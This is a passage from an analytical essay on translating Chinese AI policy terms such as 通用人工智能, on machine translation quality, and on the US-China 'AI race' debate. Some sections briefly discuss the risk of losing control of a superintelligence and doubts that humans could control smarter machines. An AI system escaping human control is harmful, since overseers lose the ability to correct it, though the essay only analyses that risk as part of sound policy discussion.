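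But the passage Chan quotes from the article does not fit this conclusion very well. The article adds that general AI is "also known as strong AI" (又称强人工智能) and can draw inferences as a person does. Strong AI usually means AI that matches the human mind, which Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University had warned researchers not even to touch. The article's example is a more modest system that takes in text, images and speech and, when given a new task, recalls related experience and solves the problem creatively. Chatbots could already do a little of this in 2023. The writer seems to have borrowed a definition of AGI and illustrated it with a more capable chatbot.

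ChinaTalk's Sceptic also looks at how ministries carried out the policy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology offered funding for 通用人工智能 alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces, and the projects it described were for data centres with only 1,024 graphics chips. The small scale suggests a lack of urgency, but it is weak evidence about what the term means, because a ministry can believe in human-level AI and still start small. "General-purpose AI" is therefore a somewhat better translation of the term in the 2023 statement than "AGI", but a translator who chose either should have told readers about the other.

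The "AI+" plan of August 2025 is the State Council's programme for spreading AI through science, industry, public services and government. Chan finds no direct reference to AGI in it, but Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, writes that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". The passages he quotes from the plan are about intelligent agents, large models for science, "AI-native enterprises" and an "intelligent economy". He calls these capabilities "AGI-adjacent", but none of the passages contains the term 通用人工智能.

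Johnson interprets a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry in a similar way. Officials there called for planning of both general and industry-specific large models. The Chinese term for the general ones, 通用大模型, refers to the kind of models behind chatbots, but Johnson concludes that AGI had become part of the "operating system" of industrial strategy. Widespread use of large models may well help China to build AGI later, but that is a forecast about technology, and the wording itself does not support it. The "AI+" plan does not support either translation.

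### The sentence in the 2026 Five-Year Plan

The twelve-character clause in the Five-Year Plan follows a list of techniques to encourage: multimodal models, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, in which many agents work together. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, contains both translations. Johanna Costigan, an independent writer, translates it as "general-purpose AI" and calls the phrase "as close to a mention of AGI as the FYP gets". Paul Triolo of the Asia Society writes that the planners even want to "explore" artificial general intelligence. Costigan co-edited the forum, so she evidently let Triolo's reading appear alongside her own.

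Qian thinks the balance has shifted towards AGI, because the plan asks the country to explore 通用人工智能 and, in the next sentence, to promote 通用大模型, general-purpose large models. If the drafters had meant today's models by 通用人工智能, they would have been asking the country to explore and promote the same thing. The choice of verbs also supports the AGI reading, since people explore, rather than promote, what they do not yet have.

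She also traces the plan's vocabulary to scientists who speak about AGI. In a 2025 speech on AGI, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University described how swarms of agents produce collective intelligence. Zhou Bowen wrote in 2024 about combining general and specialised models on the way to AGI, and the plan asks for both to develop in parallel. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 at a session chaired by Xi Jinping, understands AGI as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world. We cannot know that any of these men influenced the drafters, but drafters who used so many of their phrases had probably heard what they meant by the main term.

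A document that Johnson cites further supports Qian's argument. In May 2023 the Beijing city government called for "exploring new paths" for 通用人工智能 (探索通用人工智能新路径) through embodied and brain-inspired systems. The national plan has almost the same clause, and its list of techniques also includes embodied AI. Officials were therefore already using the phrase for approaches that went beyond language models.

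The commentators overlook a passage in the plan's box on brain science, where the drafters ask researchers to build 类脑通用智能系统, which Euclera translates as "a brain-inspired general intelligence system". This general intelligence is modelled on the brain, so the phrase is hard to read as meaning software with many uses. Costigan's remark about how close the plan gets to AGI therefore needs correcting.

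Costigan's translation still has some merit. In the sentence about large models, 通用 clearly means "general-purpose", because the drafters contrast it with 专用, "specialised". A consistent translator would write "general-purpose" in both places. The Chinese clause also has no word for "towards". It literally calls for exploring "general AI development paths", which could mean ways of developing a field that already exists. Qian, Costigan and Euclera all add "toward" or "towards", which makes general AI sound like a goal still to be reached.

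Euclera's translators also describe the government as "actively" exploring, although the Chinese has only the verb. They translate "large models" as "large language models", even though the list just before it begins with models that handle images and sound as well as text. Both changes are small, but the added "actively" could lead an analyst to overestimate Beijing's enthusiasm.

Because the plan separates the term from large models, it is very unlikely that the drafters meant only today's systems. They may have meant AI that matches people or AI that is much more versatile than a chatbot, and the text doesn't make clear which. "AGI" was not a defensible translation in 2017, but it is in 2026, provided readers also learn that the plan sets no date for the goal and, in this passage, allocates no money to it.

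Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But the 2017 plan used the same Chinese characters, so the claim can be true only if they meant something else then or if that plan was not consequential. Few people who follow Chinese AI policy would accept the second explanation.

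### The dispute among translators and analysts

CSET's translators give both translations in a footnote to their English version of Yuan's 2025 interview with Zhu Song-Chun, the scientist developing the digital child Tongtong. They chose "general purpose AI" because, they explain, Chinese writers who use the term "are usually referring to a broadly capable form of AI" and not to AI that resembles human cognition.

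That rule is a bad fit for Zhu, though it may be a good one for the trade press. In the interview he says general AI must be able to complete unlimited tasks, find tasks for itself and make decisions based on its own values. He designed the Tong Test for it, drawing on the tests that doctors and psychologists use to follow infants' development. He thinks digital people and robots should have the same range of expression as human beings. Few American definitions of AGI are this close to human cognition. A reader who skips the footnote will think Zhu is discussing versatile software, and may miss how much he disagrees with people who expect AGI from larger language models.

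The English headline begins "The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence", while the Chinese describes 通用人工智能 only as a technological competition and a struggle over who controls the narrative. The translator added the idea of a race towards a finishing line.

Hannas and Chang, who work at the same centre, say in Kuo's interview that the difference between the Chinese and English terms is a myth. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that authors use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. "Both sides are talking the same endgame," they say. The translator's note refers readers to a 2022 study by Hannas, Chang and two colleagues for a fuller discussion, so the disagreement is between people who know each other's work.

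Nobody else in the debate has mentioned reading nearly as many documents, and an author who writes "AGI" after the Chinese term clearly has the English label in mind. But we can't tell from the label how the author defines it. China Electronics News could have added "AGI" in brackets to its sentence about large models without changing what it meant. Chan makes the same point about local governments, whose documents use "AI" and the term for AGI almost interchangeably. If Chinese officials have borrowed the English word for a wider range of things, the English and Chinese terms can be interchangeable in documents even though the two countries mean different things by them.

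Analysts' assumptions strongly affect how they read Beijing's 2023 measures. The city promised shared computing power, open datasets, research on large models and applications in medicine, finance and self-driving cars, as well as the new paths through embodied and brain-inspired systems. Johnson considers this the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as an achievable goal, while Chan thinks it hardly differs from any other discussion of AI. Most of the items fit Chan's description and the one about new paths fits Johnson's, so the measures could fairly be called a policy for large models with some money for longer-term research.

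Johnson also reads other local initiatives as steps towards AGI, such as a competition for applications of 通用人工智能 that more than 120 companies entered in Inner Mongolia in December 2023. Nobody has built AGI, so the companies can't have been competing to apply it. His article is also inconsistent. He quotes the 2017 plan's phrase to show that the Party has always counted AGI among its frontier goals, but later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" 通用人工智能 by name.

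Johnson's broader argument relies less on the term than on how the state organises research. He thinks the Party treats frontier breakthroughs and wide deployment as parts of a single strategy, so an official who talks only about deployment has not given up on the frontier. This is reasonable, since Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that scientists should "bravely venture" into unexplored areas of AI, which shows ambition even without the word AGI. The analysts therefore disagree mostly about Chinese policy and only partly about vocabulary. Even if they agreed on how to translate the term, Johnson would still think that AGI was central to Beijing's strategy, and Chan would still point to the government's modest timelines and its comparison of AI with the internet.

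In early 2025, ChinaTalk gave the Sceptic the stronger case on government policy but warned that this could change. The Five-Year Plan came out a year later. Taking it into account, Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that officials are interested in the idea but don't organise their policy around it. That description fits all four documents better than either extreme.

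To learn more about how Chinese authors use 通用人工智能, a researcher could collect passages that define it, sort them by author and year, and count how many of the definitions mention human abilities. The search could start with Hannas and Chang's collection. The results would probably differ between ministries, companies and laboratories, and translators could then decide case by case how to translate the term.

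### Xi Jinping and "the dominant position"

An earlier case from outside AI had larger political consequences. Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist writing for CSIS, examined a November 2020 US State Department report on China. The report quoted a 2013 speech by Xi, part of which the Party journal *Qiushi* reprinted in 2019. In the English version it used, Xi wanted a future in which China would "win the initiative and have the dominant position". The department took this as evidence that China sought to rebuild the world order according to its own vision.

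The Chinese phrase is 赢得主动、赢得优势、赢得未来, or "win the initiative, win the advantage, win the future". Johnston notes that Chinese list commas separate the parts, so nothing in the grammar makes dominance the result of the other wins. 优势 can mean a dominant position, as he concedes, but it usually means an advantage. China Daily had translated the phrase in 2013 as "gain initiative and advantages to win the future".

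Johnston, who calls the phrase a "rhetorical fist pump", then looked at how people in China use it. It appears in articles about technology in Hunan province, students' prospects, the Covid-19 pandemic and the faults of lazy young officials. He found it 24 times on the website of the Central Party School, where the subjects were similarly mixed. Of 381 academic articles on Xi's thinking about diplomacy, only one used it. In the 2013 speech it follows a call to build a socialism superior to capitalism, words that Deng Xiaoping used in 1987 when talking about ending poverty in China.

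Johnston gives strong evidence against the translation but much less about China's aims. A slogan that politicians use so broadly can't prove or disprove a plan for world domination. Johnston accepts that internal documents might support the State Department's reading, though he knows of none. The department also had other evidence, but the mistranslation appeared in its report's first major quotation, and others repeated it. Hal Brands, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, cited it when he argued that the debate over China's intentions was growing stale.

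One of the three parts of the phrase has since appeared in Xi's remarks on AI. At the Politburo session in April 2025, he called on the country to 占领先机、赢得优势. Johnson translates this as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", which is close to the Chinese except for "decisive", since 先机 means an early chance. The wording in the State Department's report would have made Xi appear to demand the dominant position in AI. That would have seemed new and alarming to English readers, although Chinese officials also use the phrase when discussing the training of junior staff.

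The English version of Xi's speech gave a common phrase an unlikely meaning, which a competent reviewer could have caught. But 通用人工智能 is ambiguous in Chinese too, so even a careful translator has to choose a meaning.

### Notes and double renderings

Many translators would reply that readers can deal with these changes in meaning without mastering Chinese. The translator can print the Chinese characters after a difficult word, give the alternative translation and briefly explain the choice. CSET did so for Zhu's interview, and although its choice was doubtful, the note gave readers enough information to disagree with it. Another note in the same interview explains that "self-media" (自媒体) means news accounts that individuals run on WeChat and similar platforms.

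Corrections are also easy to publish. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the State Council's AI plan first called it the "Next Generation" plan. In October 2018 the editor, Graham Webster, changed this to "New Generation", which is closer to the Chinese 新一代, added a dated note explaining the change and kept the old version available. "Next" suggests that the technology is still to come, while "new" can also cover what engineers are already building. Chan still wrote "Next-Generation" in 2026, so a correction can take many years to spread.

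Johnston proposes stronger measures. Translations that could affect policy might go through double-blind peer review, in which the reviewer and the translator don't know each other's names. A pool of experts could comment on a translation on a shared website. Authors could also add a note or appendix that lists alternative translations and explains their choice. Peer review would suit a government department about to base a strategy on a sentence, but it is too slow for a weekly newsletter. Adding a note takes almost no work, and it would have been enough in the State Department's case.

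Euclera translates 通用人工智能 as "general AI", which follows the Chinese word for word and avoids choosing between "AGI" and "general-purpose AI". Without a note, though, readers won't know that there was a choice to make, and most will probably take "general AI" to mean AGI. Translators would do better to choose according to the author. "AGI" suits Zhu and Wu, while "general-purpose AI" suits CCID's market report. The drafters of the Five-Year Plan may have been content to let scientists and economic planners each read the phrase in their own way, so a translation of the Plan should include both terms in the text itself.

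Translators' notes reach only people who open the translation. Columnists and officials quote a phrase without its footnote, and headlines have no room for one. But the people who write reports for officials do read translations, so a note could stop an error before anyone repeats it.

Careful notes on terms would prevent many misreadings of policy documents but would do little to bring Chinese philosophers more English readers. English readers have ignored Zhao's essay on superintelligence even though its main term, 超级智能, matches the English word well. Changes of meaning do the most damage in texts that many analysts already read and quote, and these seldom include Chinese essays about civilisation.

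An executive order of 29 September 2026 created a similar difficulty for Chinese translators by directing US agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the legal definition did not change. A Chinese translator who writes 超级智能 will make an American notice about ordinary office software look like a policy on superintelligence. Writing 人工智能 gives the right meaning, but Chinese readers won't learn that Washington has changed the name. Here too the translator can write 人工智能, put the American term in brackets and add a sentence about the order.

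## Whether machine translation closes the gap

People who know no Chinese can now paste Zhao Tingyang's essay on superintelligence into a chatbot and read it in English a minute later. This makes it possible to test the view that English speakers read little Chinese writing on AI because too few people translate it. If that view is right and the software translates well, nearly free translation should close most of the gap. It should change little if English speakers lack a reason to open these texts, a way to find them or the background to understand them.

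### How well language models translate Chinese

The largest recent test is Tencent's *HardMTBench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which ran 22 systems in both directions on 10,000 difficult pairs of Chinese and English texts from twelve fields. Another AI model marked each translation from 0 to 100. The best systems, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored about 91 into English, compared with about 95 on an older and easier test. Microsoft Translator, a dedicated translation engine, scored 78.

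The table gives averages for five of the fields, across all 22 systems and both directions.

| Field | Quality score | Terms that matched the expected translation |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 92 | 58% |
| Law | 92 | 59% |
| Science and technology | 88 | 66% |
| Academic books and papers | 87 | 56% |
| History | 76 | 45% |

History scores lowest because its texts are full of old official titles, personal names and allusions. The scores for terms understate accuracy because the test counts a correct synonym as a miss. The twelve fields don't include philosophy, but an essay on superintelligence would probably score between academic books and history, depending on how often its author quotes the classics. Developers have released stronger models since this test, so scores would probably be higher now.

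Price is no longer an obstacle. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had AI agents translate roughly the first 8,000 words of each of fifteen recent novels, with several rounds of automatic review. Subscriptions for the whole experiment cost $400, or about a third of a cent per translated word. Fifteen keen readers compared the results with the published human translations. In side-by-side comparisons of short passages, they chose the human version 522 times out of 772. For whole excerpts, they preferred the human version 19 times out of 30, which could be chance, and they correctly identified the machine version only 17 times out of 30. The novels were French, Polish and Japanese, so this is only a rough guide to Chinese. Essays probably lose less in translation than novels, because people read them mainly for the argument.

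The same experiment gives a reason to distrust Tencent's scores, because every automatic scoring method that Ferstler and colleagues tried favoured the machine translations, although the readers preferred the human ones. *From Words to Worlds* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in scores for Chinese. The paper collected 7,959 sentences containing idioms, slang or references to Chinese customs, and compared standard scores with human judgements of whether the cultural phrase had come through. The best standard score correlated at only 0.45 with the human judgements. It gave high marks to a mistranslation of 吃软不吃硬 (literally "eats soft, not hard", said of someone who gives in to coaxing but not to force) and lower marks to a good translation of a phrase about nepotism. Such scores detect omitted phrases fairly reliably but often fail to detect phrases that have been translated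 too literally or made bland.

Human judgements of how well current models translate Chinese essays are hard to find. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main yearly contest. In 2025 it tested 60 systems on 30 language pairs and had people judge half of the pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). It also used harder texts because the old ones had become too easy for strong systems. But none of the 23 language pairs announced for the 2026 general contest involves translating into English (WMT26, 2026). In a separate contest, people did judge literary translations from Chinese into English (*Findings of the WMT 2024 Shared Task on Discourse-Level Literary Translation*, 2024), but those systems are now two years old.

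In older tests, models had most trouble with idioms and cultural references. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) checked 900 translations from nine systems and found that even the best, GPT-4, got 28 per cent of the idioms wrong. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (Wang and Di, 2026) used 500 passages from the classic novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Japanese and Chinese evaluators gave the best machine translation into Japanese 3.89 out of 5, against 4.27 for a celebrated human translation. The models did worst on customs, kinship and institutions. English may be harder still, since Japanese shares many characters and religious ideas with Chinese. Wang and Di give the example of 布衣, literally "coarse clothes", which in old texts means an ordinary person. An English reader would take the literal translation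 to be about clothing.

### Party slogans and classical quotations

Chinese essays on AI often contain party phrases and lines from the classics, and mistranslating either can distort the argument. For political language, the evidence is somewhat reassuring. In *Faithful or evasive?*, Zhu and Yin (2026) asked four Chinese and four American models to rank five English versions of each of 20 political and policy terms by quality. For 韬光养晦, an old maxim now associated with China's cautious foreign policy under Deng Xiaoping, the choices included "hiding one's capabilities while biding one's time", "keeping a low profile" and "strategic restraint". On average, all eight models ranked the most literal version of each term first, and the two countries' models did not differ significantly.

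The result suggests that an American reader need not worry much about whether a Chinese or an American model does the translating. But it does not show what a model writes when it has no good version to choose from, and Zhu and Yin cite earlier work in which ChatGPT watered down distinctively Chinese political terms. A literal version can mislead too. "Hiding one's capabilities" makes the policy sound like a deception, while "keeping a low profile" makes it sound harmless, and a reader who sees only one will not know that translators disagree.

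Zhang, Ji and Zou (2026), in *Differentiating DeepSeek AI-generated translations from NMT translations and human translations*, compared official English versions of Chinese government white papers with new ones by DeepSeek and Google. The two machine versions resembled each other more than either resembled the human one. The human translators used more words that link statements, such as those that mark a cause or refer back to something already mentioned. In an essay, a missing "therefore" can turn an argument into a list of claims. But the study measured style and did not test readers, and the official translations were done before 2013.

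Classical Chinese causes a different kind of error. In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026), scholars who had used language models in their research listed the mistakes that had misled them, including missing subjects and objects, wrong pronouns and wrong words. Classical authors often leave out the subject, so the translator has to work out who is acting. In the story of Bian Que, which Yang Qingfeng's team at Fudan University uses to argue for early regulation of AI, a wrong pronoun could make it seem that the duke fled, when it was the physician who did.

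### A phrase from Wang Peng's essay

Zilan Qian published Claude's translation of an essay on the wrong road to AGI that Wang Peng wrote for Tencent Research Institute. Wang blames 讲故事的人 for the fact that no company can leave the race. Claude translated this as "storytellers", so in the English version everyone has to run in the same direction once "storytellers" have chosen it. The translation is correct word for word (讲 means "tell", 故事 "story" and 人 "person"), but an English reader may think of novelists, or of people with a gift for explaining things.

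In Chinese business talk, 讲故事 also means selling investors a grand vision, often with a hint that there is little behind it. So Wang is accusing fundraisers of choosing the technology, a more specific charge than the English suggests. Han and colleagues would probably call this literalisation, where a translation keeps the surface meaning but loses the customary one. A short note would be enough to fix it: "To 'tell stories' (讲故事) is also slang for pitching a vision to investors."

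People who read the whole essay can probably work this out, because Wang later describes Altman and Musk telling stories about nuclear fusion and data centres in space to keep investors spending. But Qian also quotes the passage in her introduction, before readers reach that explanation.

Qian did add a note to another phrase. In a passage on electricity, Claude wrote that the problem was not an "East-West gap" but a matter of mathematics and physics. A reader familiar with Chinese policy might think of "East Data, West Compute", a state programme that sends computing work from China's crowded east to western provinces with more power. Qian explains in her note that Wang probably means the gap between the United States and China. The context supports her, since Wang is answering people who think China's plentiful electricity will win it the AI race. Her "probably" is also useful, because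 readers could not tell from Claude's smooth English that the meaning was uncertain.

A chatbot can write such notes if someone asks it to, but a reader who sees only "storytellers" has no reason to ask. An editor could have the model list every phrase with a second meaning and then check the list, because some systems add cultural explanations that the original does not support. Han and colleagues call this error over-interpretation. Users can also give a model a glossary that tells it, for instance, to print both English versions of 通用人工智能. WMT26 now tests whether systems follow such instructions and counts failures as translation errors.

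### Translators and their software

In 2024 an English-to-Chinese translator wrote an op-ed for the *Financial Times*' Chinese site, which Ding presented to English readers in ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?* She thought ChatGPT's translations were often rough and no better than Google Translate's. She found it more useful as a consultant that could suggest natural Chinese expressions at any hour, as her sister, a linguist, used to do.

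One of her examples came from an online argument about whether bilingual children learn to speak later. An academic abstract reported "limited evidence" that they do. Google Translate and ChatGPT both translated the phrase into Chinese as meaning some evidence, though not much. Academics use it to mean that the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion, so the translations made the claim seem better supported than it was.

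Her view of the software's quality is out of date. On Tencent's test, GPT-5.5 beat Microsoft's engine by more than 13 points when translating into English, and *Automated evaluation of LLMs for effective machine translation of Mandarin Chinese* (2026) cites research in which even GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched junior human translators. Her forecast for the profession has held up better. She compared software to McDonald's and ready-made meals, and expected the best human translators to become a luxury, like chefs at three-star restaurants. The rest, she thought, would have to combine translation with other skills, such as writing prompts.

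Qian already works in a similar way. She used Claude to translate Wang's essay, then cut a long passage promoting his own education product and added an introduction and notes. She did not ask Wang's permission, and pointed out that Chinese websites translate her work in the same way. An institution would have to be more careful, because the author's copyright still applies to a machine translation. Her involvement also gave readers someone to ask, which a machine translation alone would not have done. After she questioned Wang's claims about water in her notes, one reader asked in the comments what people in China think about data centres' water use.

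Stefan Messingschlager, a historian at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, thinks better software will not solve the main problem. His *Lost in translation* distinguishes competence (language and data) from expertise (context and judgement). His example is Xi Jinping's "common prosperity" campaign of 2021. Western headlines announced a return to Maoism, although Chinese officials had said the policy was not egalitarianism and did not mean robbing the rich.

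"Common prosperity" is a good translation of 共同富裕, so the example supports Messingschlager's point about context. It is weaker evidence against AI, because human journalists wrote the headlines that missed the context, and a model that can search Chinese sources could find the officials' written explanations and put them beside the slogan. Messingschlager also asserts that algorithms miss irony, dissent and historical allusion, but reports no test of this.

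### Finding the right text

On the Future of Life Institute podcast *Inside China's AI Strategy*, the host asked Ding whether AI could multiply his translation work by ten, a hundred or a thousand. Ding said he hoped so. He already puts every text through Google Translate first, which he called one of the biggest improvements to his work. But he estimated that he spends only about half his time translating, analysing and taking notes. He spends the other half finding texts worth translating, by following WeChat accounts, watching what colleagues in China share and learning which sources are reliable. He called this "really the hardest part", and said volunteers who want to contribute get stuck there too.

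His estimate puts a limit on what better translation alone can do. If software takes over a share $s$ of the work and the rest takes as long as before, output grows by a factor of

$\frac{1}{1-s}$

If software did the translating half of Ding's work ($s = 1/2$), he could publish twice as much. The actual gain would be smaller, because that half includes analysis he would still want to do himself. For him to publish ten times as much, software would have to do 90 per cent of the work, including most of the searching.

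Software may eventually help with the search. Ding sees CSET's search tool, Scout, as an early attempt. A current model could read and rank thousands of WeChat posts a day, but someone would have to decide what makes a post interesting to people abroad, which Ding's host called taste. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model can match Ding's choices. ChinAI's archive would make a good test, since researchers could give a model all the articles from each week and see how often it picked the one that Ding did.

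Readers without Ding's experience face the same difficulty. A browser can translate a page once they open it, but they still need a reason to open it. Ding was led to Zhao's essay by a friend, and a chatbot would not have led him there.

### Whether more people are reading

There seem to be no public figures on subscribers or citations over time that would show whether English speakers read more Chinese writing on AI than they did in 2023. The few available figures are mixed. ChinaTalk has grown, but it now translates little. In the 2024 issue with the op-ed, ChinAI reported "a bit of a lull in paid subscriptions". ChinAI is free to read, so the lull may be more about willingness to pay than about interest. The machine translation of *AI 2027* into Chinese had 105 views, which suggests that translation alone attracts few readers, though many people in China could read the English original.

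Subscriber numbers would not settle the question, because newsletters don't count people who read Chinese essays through a browser's translation button. That kind of reading may have grown without anyone noticing. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 also drew attention to Chinese AI just as translation was improving, so either could have caused a rise in readership after that date.

Citations would be more informative, especially those by writers who read no Chinese. Before 2023 these writers depended almost entirely on human translations. If they now cite Chinese essays that nobody has published in English, machine translation has helped them. If they still cite only what Ding and other editors have chosen, they probably need guidance on what to read more than they need translations. A count of Chinese works cited in English reports should therefore record whether each report's author reads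 Chinese and whether someone had already published the work in English.

A newsletter could run a quicker test by sending half its subscribers a machine translation alone and the other half the same translation with a human editor's introduction and notes. It would then compare how many in each group finished the essay and could explain its argument a week later. Both versions would need the same label, because Ferstler and colleagues found that people tend to prefer whichever translation they believe a human wrote.

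## How wider reading would change the debate about AI futures

People who want English speakers to read more Chinese writing on AI usually expect it to make readers less sure that China is racing America to superintelligence, and to introduce them to ideas about the future that are seldom discussed in English. There is some evidence for both effects, but people who already have a strong view of China often find support for it in whatever they read.

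### The case that China is not racing

Many American politicians and company heads treat the race as a fact. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, names as further examples Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who both argue that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do.

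Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, called this story "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2025 paper. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument at length. Its core is that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost everyone who promotes the stronger versions of the story is in the West.

In The Wire China in September 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued that the real race is between American companies, which point to China when they want more power stations, fewer state laws and access to copyrighted data. They reported that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and thought today's models were promising but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target. They wanted companies to adopt AI so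 that the economy could rely less on cheap exports. Nobody had found signs of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors and published by Transformer in spring 2026, looks at money and motives. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies most committed to AGI, had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's financial motive does not show that the claim is false, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence. Transformer has interests of its own. Its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for work at CSET and RAND, which the article names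 among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's fears.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain what is at stake if the story is wrong. They see three dangers in a race:

- The United States could lose it.
- It could lead to war. Governments might hand nuclear decisions to machines, and because nobody can count AI as they count missiles, both sides might expect to win.
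- People could lose control of AI altogether, because laboratories in a hurry spend less time on alignment and share less of what they learn.

Rendall and his co-authors fear that Beijing will feel compelled to race if American officials keep insisting that it already is. This makes the claim that China isn't racing urgent for them, but they make it cautiously, writing that China is not "obviously talking or behaving" as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public". Ó hÉigeartaigh admits a similar limit, which is that he cannot see into China's defence sector.

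Some of what Chinese military scholars think is public, but few foreigners have read it. In January 2025 *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, printed an essay on AGI and war by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defence University. A full English translation did not appear until 2026. Hu was the chief designer of the military's first large computer war-gaming system. The two think AGI will do much more than improve existing weapons. They worry that it will favour the attacker and so tempt states to strike first, and they doubt that people could control a machine cleverer than themselves. They also want the military to prepare for a surprise attack by an enemy's AGI. The essay shows that some Chinese strategists are thinking about AGI that exceeds human intelligence, but not that anyone in the military is building it.

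### The case that China is racing

People who believe China is pursuing AGI point first to its companies. DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of all its departments and become a "driving force" in AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*, and Zhipu plans to put the money from a share listing towards the same goal. By November 2026, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. He also quotes Tencent's chief AI scientist, who called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

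The state helps these companies. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, state-backed laboratories and a national network to pool computing power from public and private data centres, but Transformer's article finds no concerted effort to centralise computing. Both can be right, because renting out pooled capacity to thousands of users is different from giving one laboratory enough chips for a record training run. But a government that had built such a network could concentrate chips in one laboratory more quickly.

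Chinese officials have also refused to slow down. In *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that Beijing sees calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* reports that the apocalypse feels like a first-world problem to some engineers in Chinese laboratories, since they still trail the Americans by months or more.

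Nobody has produced public evidence of a Chinese state crash programme for superintelligence, so Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's narrower claim still stands. Their broader picture looks less accurate now. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026, published after their article, includes the disputed term for AGI, and several Chinese companies are now plainly chasing the American leaders with official support. Companies in a hurry can neglect safety whether or not a government has ordered them to win, so the third danger, losing control, does not depend on Beijing's intentions.

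### Knowing more and racing anyway

A reader could learn all this and still want America to race. In January 2025, Jim VandeHei and a colleague at the news site Axios reported that every background conversation with President Biden's top officials came back to beating China. In September 2026, VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, gave a more accurate account of what China wants, much closer to Ó hÉigeartaigh's, in which China is "obsessed with state control and adoption". But he still presented AI as a contest with China, calling it "a much different war for AI supremacy".

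In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes a trip to Washington where several people told her that America could slow down more comfortably once it was further ahead of China. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Some of them reasoned that America is good at building the most advanced models and China is good at putting AI to use, so America would lose its only advantage if it slowed down. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke hoped that people who understood China's focus on adoption would feel less need to race, but the people making this argument see that focus as a reason to hurry.

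She thinks the fear is mainly psychological, and that people pick out the evidence that feeds it. They mistake ambitions for achievements, and a few examples for the whole picture. For example, they notice when a famous researcher such as Yao Shunyu goes home to China, although of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. The ambitions often come from central policy documents, which are what the best-funded translators translate, so translating more of them could make the fear worse.

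Other kinds of text might do more to reduce it. A reader who knew only the government's plans would be surprised that Lin Junyang of Alibaba, speaking at the AGI-Next summit, rated a Chinese company's chances so low.

### Living beside other intelligences

The second benefit, a wider range of ideas, would matter even if everyone agreed about the race. English-language authors who write about superintelligence usually ask whether people will control it or lose to it. Rendall and colleagues, for example, compare people trying to control a superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult.

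In *智创未来，未来已来* (roughly "Intelligence Creates the Future, and the Future Is Here"), Li Deyi (李德毅, 2026), a computer engineer and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, divides human history into three cognitive revolutions. The first came with writing and education about 5,000 years ago and the second with the science of the past 500 years. In the third, which he thinks has begun, human and machine intelligence live and create together (共生共创). This idea is similar to the view of Song's Daoist and Confucian authors, who find a place for machines among other beings.

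People who expect to share the world with machines have to ask what a good relationship with them would look like, a question that gets little attention in a debate about control. The question of control still matters, because a weaker party can live well beside a stronger one only if the stronger one is willing, and nobody knows how to make sure that a superintelligence would be. The idea of sharing the world with machines also has Western supporters, such as the philosopher Simon Friederich, who published an article in 2024 that proposed "symbiosis, not alignment" as the goal for liberal democracies.

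In his interview with People's Daily (2026), Zeng Yi says that the usual method of training a model on human feedback will probably fail with a superintelligence. He thinks a system that may be aware of itself would be safer if it developed its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism, instead of depending on ethical rules imposed from outside.

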